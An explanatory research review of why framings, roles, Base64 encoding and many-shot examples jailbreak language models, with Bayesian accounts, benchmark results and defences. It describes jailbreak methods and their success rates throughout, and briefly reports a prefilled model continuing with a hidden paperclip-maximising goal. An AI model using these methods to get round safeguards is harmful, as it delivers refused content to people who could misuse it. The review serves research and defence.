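# Why certain words and framings jailbreak language models: learned associations and the outputs they bring back

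## What is a jailbreak, and in what sense can words trigger one?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or writing malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are long and technical, but many just reword the original request by making it part of a story, giving it to a character to answer, or putting it in the past tense. Whether we should expect rewording to work depends on what the models learned in training, and in what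 order.

### How a model learns to predict, and then to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of books, news articles, code and forum posts, and adjust its parameters to make the token that comes next more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the result a base model and point out that a model must learn a lot to predict text well. It needs the algorithm for multiplying to continue a worked multiplication, and some representation of a man's motives to continue a story in which a colleague asks him for a reference for a job he secretly wants himself. They use the word persona for the characters, real or fictional, that a model learns to simulate through this training.

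The text that comes before a phrase changes which words are likely to follow it. After the title of an apple cake recipe, "You will need" is likely to be followed by flour and butter. After a formal notice to the tenants of a building, the likely continuation is a signed form. After a storybook villain has locked the hero in a tower, it is probably a taunt, such as "more than luck to get out." The opening changes what sort of text the three words belong to, and this changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

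A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues describe formatting the input as a dialogue, perhaps with some sample conversations first, so that a helpful answer becomes the most probable continuation of the assistant's turn. Developers then change the model's parameters again in post-training.

One form of post-training uses supervised examples, which are requests paired with the answers that the model should learn to reproduce. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises, averaged over the examples:

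−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is token number t of the target answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token. This is still next-token prediction, on a different selection of text. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful requests whose target answer is a polite refusal. The same paper cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the training pairs refusals was often enough to get safe responses to around 95% of toxic prompts. The experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a larger share, with 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones.

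Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A method such as direct preference optimization raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies. The phrasing of the refusals also matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model generated under a special instruction. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training it to produce them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget earlier training. The self-generated ones taught it to refuse unsafe requests without those side effects.

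Refusal is a tendency that further training can strengthen or weaken. The instruction tuning in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) made attacks less successful but increased over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that had learned to refuse from supervised examples became less likely to refuse harmful requests after preference training on general chat data. Their refusal rate fell by 6.8 or 9.1 percentage points, depending on the text used at the end of pretraining.

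A refusal is also a continuation, one that training has made probable after certain requests. In Deutschlandfunk's *Ob ChatGPT oder Claude*, the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel explains that, in practice, a language model has no fixed if-then rules, and that it receives both the developer's instructions and the user's message as text and has to weigh them against each other each time.

### What counts as a jailbreak

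*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P, which requests something developers trained the model to refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. The attacker uses an ordinary chat interface and cannot see the model's parameters or edit the earlier messages or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Wei and colleagues sort the outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses to P, and unclear cases, such as a model that describes a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness because they wanted to know how a prompt gets past the refusal. They report, anecdotally, that the answers often looked informative.

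Companies that run these models use the word more broadly. Anthropic's July 2026 draft scale of jailbreak severity applies it to unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which include separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Getting past such a classifier therefore counts as a jailbreak, even if the model's own refusal training played no part. Explaining what the model learned requires the narrower definition.

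### Framings, suffixes and backdoors

People use the word "trigger" for at least three things that share little beyond their effect. One is an ordinary framing, wording that one person could write and another understand, such as a fictional scene, the role of a security expert, or a run of innocent questions that leads up to the real one. Kumari describes several of these in *Explained*, a 2026 introduction for newspaper readers. Nobody built in their effect on purpose. A framing that works relies on something the model had already learned, and developers can weaken it with further training. Deutschlandfunk reports that claiming a request is only for a novel hardly works any more.

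An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that makes a model less likely to refuse a request when added to the end of it. The string need not make sense to a reader. A backdoor is a phrase that triggers a behaviour because someone, deliberately or by accident, supplied training examples that linked the two.

Of these, only the backdoor much resembles a password. A framing changes the probability of getting the refused content, which is often above zero already. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, fifty harmful requests in their original wording, a hundred times each, at a common default setting for randomness. A judge model counted a success for half of the requests, though no jailbreak was used. So "this context triggers a jailbreak" can only mean that the context makes the refused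 content more likely, and someone has to measure by how much.

### Why success rates do not compare

Researchers usually report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests, under a given framing, that a judge marks as answered. The judge is the first source of trouble. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with the same fifty requests each time, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score. The third judge is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, working from a published rubric called StrongREJECT, which gives zero to a refusal and otherwise grades how specific and convincing the answer is. Averaged over the three models, some of the results were these:

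| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 translated the request back into English. These replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. The judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier passed none of the replies to the science-fiction story and the rubric passed more than a third.

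Human labels can help to decide which judge to trust. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six automated judges on two sets of English replies that people had labelled. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human label in 92.3% of cases on one set and 95.2% on the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed in 85.5% of cases on the second set, but people had rejected more than a third of the replies it counted as successes.

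These errors do not cancel out. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, jailbreaks succeed half of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly failures counted as successes on the first system and missed successes on the second.

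The number of attempts matters just as much. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A chance of 1% per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request and the second on a single reply. They also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2, fifty times each at a very high randomness setting, and reached a success rate of 83%. The strongest jailbreak in an earlier large comparison had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A framing has therefore been shown to work only if it succeeds more often than repeating the unmodified request.

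The requests can also inflate the measured success rate, because answering a harmless one counts as a success even though no safeguard has failed. The earlier comparison used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be clearly fine in two.

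A test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero on the harmful ones. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each adversarial prompt with a benign counterpart and reports over-refusal alongside risk. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) likewise reports refusal on a harmless set and a toxic set. Its detector looks for patterns in the first 400 characters of a reply, so the toxic figure measures refusal and doesn't show whether the rest of the reply is safe.

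Some evaluators measure other quantities, such as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls an attack universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In July 2026, finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200. The attacks came from publicly documented techniques, so new ones might still work on these models, but the result shows that a figure for a 2023 model is a poor guide to the strongest current ones.

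A jailbreak's severity is also distinct from how often it works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets zero for capability gain. Such a jailbreak could still have a very high success rate.

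The most useful comparisons for explaining why wording matters come from within a single study, where researchers test two wordings on the same model with the same requests, judge and number of tries. Even these comparisons need some care, because the judge may score replies wrongly more often when a framing makes them strange than when the framing is plain.

### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

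The hypothesis examined here is that a context jailbreaks a model because training linked that context to a kind of text in which the refused content is normal. For example, insults are out of place in an assistant's reply but expected in a quarrel between two characters, so a prompt that looks enough like the start of a quarrel makes them probable again.

Marks and colleagues report a harmless case in a post-trained model. They began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common example in writing about AI takeover of a goal a dangerous machine might have. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, and think the model likely drew on depictions of AI in its pretraining text. If so, the opening words evoked a familiar kind of story, and the model continued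 with what such stories usually contain.

In a rival explanation, Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two failure modes: conflict between safety and a model's other training objectives, and safety training that does not reach everything pretraining covered. The second can occur even if the model has not learned to associate a prompt's wording or format with harmful content. For example, a request in an unusual encoding might succeed because no refusal example looked like it, not because harmful content is normal in that encoding.

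Some results would clearly count against the hypothesis. If a framing did no better than the bare request given the same number of tries, there would be no effect to explain. If it worked equally well after researchers replaced its wording with something similar in form but without the association, the association would not explain the effect. Wei and colleagues ran a small test of this second kind on GPT-4. When they replaced an opening that sounds like agreement with a bare greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the restricted answers. That fits the hypothesis, but only for one family of prompts. The hypothesis would be weakened if meaningless strings worked through the same internal mechanism as stories and roles, or if adding and removing the relevant text in the training data left the effect unchanged.

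Marks and colleagues write that it would be evidence against their own, related view if assistants behaved in ways extremely different from any person or character in the training data, though they admit that this is often hard to judge. The same difficulty applies here, because pretraining text is so varied that almost any prompt that has worked resembles some part of it. Finding such a resemblance afterwards is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis has to predict which of two wordings will work better before anyone tries them, or what kind of text the model will write once it stops refusing.

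## How can a context make avoided content likely again?

If a context works because it resembles a kind of text in which the refused content is normal, a closer resemblance should work better, and it should be possible to calculate how close it must be. Researchers usually do this by describing a language model as a mixture of text generators. Each generator writes one kind of text, such as recipes, notices to tenants or quarrels, and has a weight, which is the probability that the model will write that kind of text when it has no context. The context is then evidence about which generator is producing the text. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such generators, so the description is only useful if it predicts something that researchers can measure.

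### Context as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort the generators into two groups, according to whether they show some unwanted behaviour, and add up each group. However many generators there were, this leaves two components:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here s is a stretch of text, P₋(s) is its probability under the unwanted component, and P₊(s) is its probability under the well-behaved one. The prior α is the weight of the unwanted component before any context. If the unwanted behaviour is insulting people, the unwanted component might consist of quarrels and the well-behaved one of an assistant's polite replies.

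Bayes' rule gives the weights once there is a context, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of the unwanted component, given the context = α / (1 − α) × P₋(context) / P₊(context)

The context multiplies the prior odds of the unwanted component by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the context is under that component than under the well-behaved one. The model's next sentence then comes from the two components in proportion to their new weights, while the model's parameters stay unchanged.

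Suppose that safety training has left the unwanted component with a prior of 0.001, and that each sentence of the context is twice as likely under it as under the well-behaved component. The prior odds are 1 to 999. Ten sentences multiply these odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives the unwanted component a weight of about 51%. Fifteen sentences multiply them by 32,768, which gives it a weight of about 97%. If better safety training cut the prior a thousandfold, to 0.000001, it would still take only twenty sentences, instead of ten, to bring the weight above 50%.

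| Sentences of context | Weight if the prior is 0.001 | Weight if the prior is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |

Most of the change happens within a few sentences. Someone who tested the first model with five sentences of context would find almost nothing wrong, but ten sentences would bring it to the tipping point. The attack success rate can also be lower than the weight. If the quarrels contain an insult only half the time, a weight of 97% gives just under a 50% chance of an insult.

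A sentence changes the odds between the two components only through the ratio of its probabilities under them. A bizarre sentence that is equally improbable under both leaves the odds unchanged. A sentence that is half as likely under the unwanted component as under the other cancels one that is twice as likely, so a polite reply in the middle of a quarrel lowers the unwanted component's weight again.

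The factor of two is made up for illustration. A single sentence that is a thousand times as likely under the unwanted component raises the odds of that component about as much as ten sentences that are each twice as likely. The account can therefore explain the effect of a one-line framing as easily as that of a long conversation. This flexibility may make it too easy to fit the account to any result, unless someone estimates the ratio before trying the framing.

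### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf and colleagues use the calculation to prove a theorem about what prompts can do. They assume every sentence has a score for a given behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it would write.

The theorem requires the unwanted component to have a weight α greater than zero and to be reliably bad, meaning that after any prompt its sentences have an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two components must also stay distinguishable. In text generated by the unwanted component, each new sentence must be more probable under that component than under the other, by a factor whose natural logarithm averages more than β, however long the text already is.

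Under these assumptions, for any positive number ε, however small, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the worked example each sentence doubles the odds, so β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about fifteen sentences for a prior of 0.001 and about twenty-five for a prior of 0.000001. The length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so an attacker needs another ten sentences for each further thousandfold cut in the prior. Doubling β halves the length. A behaviour that training has made very rare can therefore be easy to bring back if it is very distinctive.

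The same reasoning applies to some common safeguards. If a developer puts standing instructions in front of every conversation, the prompt in the theorem has to grow in proportion to their length. The model's own replies also count as evidence. An early refusal is much more probable under the well-behaved component, so it makes later refusals more likely, and the user has to supply more text to outweigh it. A developer can also generate n replies and keep the one with the best score, which adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the user needs. In the worked example, choosing the best of sixteen replies would add four sentences.

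The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that people will come across one. Its measure of behavior also covers only the next sentence, which is much less than a complete and usable answer to a harmful request. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in principle protect a model whose prior is low enough.

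To test whether real models behave like this, the researchers used stand-ins for the two components, which nobody can extract. The well-behaved one was Meta's released Llama 2 13B chat model, and the unwanted one was a copy fine-tuned on statements expressing a disagreeable personality. Comparing the two gave a β of about 20. Taken literally, this means that a typical disagreeable sentence multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so the factor of two in the worked example is extremely cautious. When the researchers gave the original chat model text in the style of its disagreeable copy, its predictions converged on the copy's. From the rate of convergence, they estimated that the model would switch to disagreeable output after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point. Standing instructions to behave well delayed the switch by about one sentence.

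As the chat model in this experiment shifted toward being disagreeable, its replies fell into two types, some disagreeable and others that tried not to be. This split supports the idea of a mixture better than the fitted numbers do, because a model that was gradually becoming less agreeable would have produced replies somewhere in between. However, the test used averages over ten samples of text and measured a personality trait, so the result may not apply to content the model refuses to produce, such as answers about weapons.

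Wolf and colleagues also repeated the measurement on a pretrained model without safety training and found a β about five times smaller. They conjecture that preference training may lower the prior of unwanted behaviour while making it more distinctive. If so, the two effects could largely cancel. In the term of the formula that depends on the prior, a fivefold rise in β offsets a fall in the prior from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

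### Why the pretrained model has an unwanted component

The theorem assumes that the unwanted component has some weight. We can expect this because the pretraining text contains examples of the behaviour, and Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Mission Impossible*. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording that asks for it. They then compare the model's distribution of answers with the distribution in the world that produced the training text, using total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

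For prompts about harmful concepts, they show that the average distance is at most

(1/h) · (average distance on the training prompts + ϱ)

where h is the share of prompts in the corpus that concern harmful concepts. The term ϱ allows for the difference between the training prompts and new ones like them, and it shrinks as the number of training prompts grows. The bound holds with a probability that one can set as close to 1 as one likes, at the price of a larger ϱ. A model that has learned its corpus well must therefore answer direct questions about harmful concepts much as the corpus does, which by their definition of a harmful concept means with harmful answers.

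How much this proves depends heavily on h. Suppose the terms in the brackets add up to 0.01. If a tenth of the prompts concern harmful concepts, the distance on those prompts is at most 0.1, so the model has to be close to its corpus. If only one in a thousand does, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because the distance can never be more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees closeness only for harmful material that is reasonably common in the corpus, though a model may well reproduce rarer material too.

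Su and colleagues also assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query only changes how probable each one is. Under this assumption, rewording a query can only raise the probability of harmful answers that were already possible. Their second theorem is that an attacker with a bounded ability to shift these probabilities will probably succeed against a safety-trained model unless training has concentrated the model's answers in an extremely safe region. But the theorem assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

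### The scaling law of many-shot jailbreaking

In the worked example, each piece of context adds to the evidence, and researchers can test this by adding the pieces one at a time. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the context, which is called in-context learning. For instance, a model given several English words with their French translations will translate the next word. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. They measured how the probability of a harmful reply to a new question rose with the number of examples.

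They tested models from 2023, among them GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. In a yes/no test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for every model they tried. The average results followed a power law:

−log P = C · n^(−r) + K

P is the probability of the harmful reply, n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, r is how fast the model learns from the context, and K is a floor that remains however many examples there are. The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and so needed fewer of them.

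Safety training changed this curve in a way that fits the worked example well. More supervised training and more reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training favours those that score well, both raised the starting level, so the harmful reply was less probable with few examples. Neither reduced r, the speed at which further examples made that reply more probable. We would expect this if safety training lowers the prior of an unwanted component but leaves the model just as able to recognise text that belongs to it.

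The shape of the curve fits less well. In the worked example, each sentence lowers −log of the unwanted component's weight by about the same amount until the odds are nearly even. A power law flattens much earlier, with each example lowering −log P by less than the one before. If r is 0.5 and K is zero, going from one example to four halves −log P, and halving it again takes twelve more.

This difference helps developers. In the worked example, cutting the prior a thousandfold adds ten sentences to what an attacker needs. Under the power law, raising the starting level, C, multiplies the number of examples needed. With r at 0.5, doubling C quadruples that number. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but doubt the protection would last, because combining the examples with another jailbreak lowers the starting level again.

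The subject of the examples also mattered. Examples that were all about discrimination failed to bring out harmful replies about deception, while examples from a range of other subjects worked about as well as examples about deception itself. A mixture with more than two components can explain this. Answers that are all about discrimination fit a writer who will discuss only that subject as well as one who will answer anything, but varied answers rule out the first writer.

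### Fitting the Bayesian curve directly

A power law summarises the data without saying why the curve has that shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from Bayes' rule and work out what the curve should be. For two tasks, the expected probability of the next example, after n examples of the first task, is

[ρ · p^(kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · q^(kn+1)] / [ρ · p^(kn) + (1 − ρ) · q^(kn)]

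Here ρ is the prior of the first task, p is the probability that task gives to its own examples, q is the probability the other task gives to them, and k lets an example count for more or less than one full update. The formula restates the worked example but separates the model's knowledge of each task from the task's prior, so we can ask whether post-training changes the knowledge or the prior.

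They trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five random processes, so that they knew the true mixture. When they fitted the Bayesian curve and three alternatives to all the data, the four did about equally well. But when they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 4.9% of the mean, against 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a power law with an extra parameter. The priors it recovered were also roughly equal, matching the equal amounts of text from the five processes.

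Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar approach to full-sized chat models and added a second way of changing what a model does, called activation steering. A model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector to these activations while the model runs. They find this vector by averaging the activations on examples of a behaviour and subtracting the average on examples of its opposite. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that examples in the context supply evidence for a behaviour and that steering changes the behaviour's prior probability.

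Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used five sets of a thousand statements, each set written to identify one persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a believer in moral nihilism, or someone who believes life has no meaning. The model had to say whether it would make a given statement, and the persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half. Each question followed between 0 and 128 examples with the persona's answers. The researchers combined 25 example counts with 33 steering strengths, drew a hundred random sequences for each combination, and recorded the probability of the answer that matched the persona.

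They fitted the results with this equation:

log odds of the persona = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−d)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the prior log odds. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and d makes later examples count for less. With d at zero and no steering, the formula is exactly the one in the worked example. Bigelow and colleagues needed d because evidence from real contexts grows more slowly than the number of examples, as the power laws had already suggested.

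The equation makes three predictions that someone could have found to be false. The probability of the persona's answer should follow an S-shaped curve as the examples accumulate. It should follow another S-shaped curve as the steering gets stronger. And because the two add up in the log odds, steering should shift the point at which the persona takes over, to

N* = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−d))

All three held up. To check them, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation on some of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the others. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the takeover points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, although the takeover points on Qwen were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.91. The equation also fitted the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98, and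 that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. In a different task, where the model had to learn swapped labels for the mood of financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

With the discount on later examples, lowering the prior increases the number of examples needed by more than it did in the worked example. Suppose d were 0.5 and a prior of 0.001 still needed ten examples. Cutting the prior to 0.000001 doubles the log odds that the examples have to overcome, so the number needed would rise to forty instead of twenty.

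These correlations are impressive, but the equation was tested only on new steering strengths, not on contexts longer than those it was fitted on. It fits averages over a hundred sequences better than it fits individual ones. It fails under very strong steering, when the model's answers drift towards chance. On phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The model also only had to answer yes or no. A model that agrees with a psychopath's statements is not necessarily willing to explain how to build a weapon, though the same mechanism probably plays some part in both.

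### Training that makes the context uninformative

The argument fails if training can bring the likelihood ratio down to 1, so that examples of bad behaviour no longer count as evidence about what comes next. Anil and colleagues tried this by training models to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples. In contexts of up to thirty examples, the starting level rose and the speed of learning stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts did no better. They concluded that neither method stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from patterns in its context.

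Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which a long run of bad examples ends with an appropriate reply. They plotted the logarithm of −log P against the logarithm of the number of examples. On this plot, a power law with no floor is a straight line, and its slope shows how fast the model learns from the context. For insults, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. For harmful questions, the slope after fine-tuning was flat or slightly positive on two of the three sets. On the third it was still −0.011, from which they estimated that jailbreaks would start to work at around 256 examples, about four times what fits in the model's context window. At 48 examples, the most they tested, the fine-tuned model gave almost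 no inappropriate replies.

The two results may be compatible. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on contexts with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on none longer. Anil and colleagues trained on ten and tested on up to thirty. Fine-tuning may make a context uninformative only up to about the length used in training, and testing the newer method on much longer contexts would settle this. The newer result also comes from one fairly small model.

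Anil and colleagues worried that if jailbreaks by example rely on the same circuits as all other learning from context, a defence might damage that ability in general. Ackerman and Panickssery's results weaken this worry. They report that their model kept its performance on harmless in-context learning and in conversation, and that over-refusal fell. A model can apparently learn to disregard one kind of evidence and still use the rest. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with fixed components would not do this, so the defence's success is a reason to doubt that real models are fixed mixtures.

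### Models that are not fixed mixtures

There are other reasons to doubt the mixture account. Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the prompt, using a context with 205 harmful examples about deception. Putting examples of refusals in front reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. This is about what we would expect if the model weighed examples as evidence, since a few refusals cannot outweigh two hundred harmful answers. Plain-language warnings before and after the prompt reduced the success rate to 2%. We could explain this within the mixture account by assigning the warnings an enormous likelihood ratio, but the simpler explanation is that the model has learned to follow instructions, and that these affect it differently from additional examples.

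*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the effect of examples as similar to a small amount of fine-tuning. The idea comes from earlier theoretical work, which showed that a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens, can carry out the same updates as training by gradient descent. On this view, a long run of bad examples temporarily changes how the model responds, rather than only selecting a component that was already there. According to the paper, the specific mechanism of many-shot jailbreaking "remains unexplained". Its proposed defence, based on this idea of drift, adds a single fixed demonstration of safe behaviour.

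The two descriptions are hard to distinguish from how often a model misbehaves, because both allow the probability to rise with the number of examples. The slow accumulation of evidence doesn't decide between them either. Wolf and colleagues note that a weaker form of their theorem still holds if the components become harder to tell apart as the context grows, though the required prompt length then depends differently on the prior. Evidence about the replies themselves would help, because a mixture can only return kinds of text that the model already had some tendency to write, while drift could in principle produce something new.

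### An unwanted component with no weight

If α is exactly zero, the prior odds are zero, and no likelihood ratio can change that. In a strict sense this never happens, because softmax, the last step in calculating a model's probabilities, gives every token, and therefore every answer, a probability above zero. But the theorem requires a component that keeps producing harmful sentences once the context has picked it out, which is much more than a tiny chance of producing one. A model whose pretraining data contained no text of that kind might have no such component.

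For models that did have such text, the evidence suggests that post-training leaves the weight small but well above zero. Llama 2 sometimes answered harmful requests in their original wording when researchers repeated them, and Su and colleagues cite a similar experiment that got a variety of harmful answers just by changing the settings for choosing tokens. Wolf and colleagues' estimates of the prior, which again depend on stand-ins, run from about one in 70 million to one in 10 trillion. At a β of 20, two or three sentences would be enough to overcome even the smallest. Anil and colleagues looked for a rise in K, the floor that would cap the probability of a harmful reply however long the context became, and found no significant change during training.

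Arora and colleagues come closest to answering this directly, because their curve separates the model's prior for a task from its knowledge of that task. They fine-tuned their small artificial models on one of the five random processes. A little of this training sharply reduced the prior for the other four but left the models' knowledge of them almost intact. With more training the knowledge began to fade as well, though larger models needed more training to suppress the other four. They then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta had trained as an assistant. Post-training made harmful behaviour less probable at the outset, but the model could still learn it from examples in the context as readily as before.

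## Why does safety training suppress these associations instead of removing them?

A model can learn to refuse the requests in its developers' safety data while keeping what it learned in pretraining, as Llama 3.1 8B apparently did in Arora and colleagues' comparison. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If so, safety training makes existing ways of refusing more likely and leaves the ability to write harmful text in place. The paper bases its argument on studies of reasoning, so applying it to refusals is a plausible guess.

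### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues looked for the cause in the training of 2023's chat models, which had learned to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These three objectives favour the same reply to most prompts, but a jailbreak can set them against each other, which they call competing objectives. In one of their examples, the user tells the model to begin its reply with cheerful words of agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in pretraining text, so the most probable continuation is an answer.

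Wei and colleagues think the training objective creates the conflict. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours replies that people would prefer. The published objective also penalised the model for moving away from the base model's predictions and rewarded it for predicting pretraining text. These terms help preserve a model's general abilities, but they also favour keeping the associations that a jailbreak exploits.

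The other failure mode, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Base64, for example, encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Pretraining includes enough Base64 for a large model to learn to follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably includes none, so the model may follow a harmful instruction in Base64 as it would a harmless one. Wei and colleagues give another example, requests for an article in the style of a website known for fake news. Safety training may never have covered that website, but its style is associated with false stories, so a learned association would explain why these requests work equally well.

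They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from spring 2023, on 32 harmful requests that came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They turned off randomness and labelled the replies by hand. These are the shares of requests that two of the models answered:

| Framing | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
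| Reply must open with a bare greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual phrases of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |

The two controls support the idea of competing objectives because they keep the form of the instruction but remove the part that should make refusal unlikely. But the sample was small. Of 32 requests, GPT-4 answered seven when told to begin with agreement and two when told to begin with a greeting.

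The Base64 results depended on how capable the model was. GPT-4 could follow the encoding and answered about a third of the requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow it, so it answered only 3% and gave unclear replies to 91%. Wei and colleagues therefore expected larger models to become vulnerable in new ways unless safety training kept up with their abilities.

Safety training can cover a particular framing thoroughly. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless question in the same framing. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 framings got it to answer. Trying 28 framings on each request makes success more likely, though one combination of techniques alone succeeded on 81% of them.

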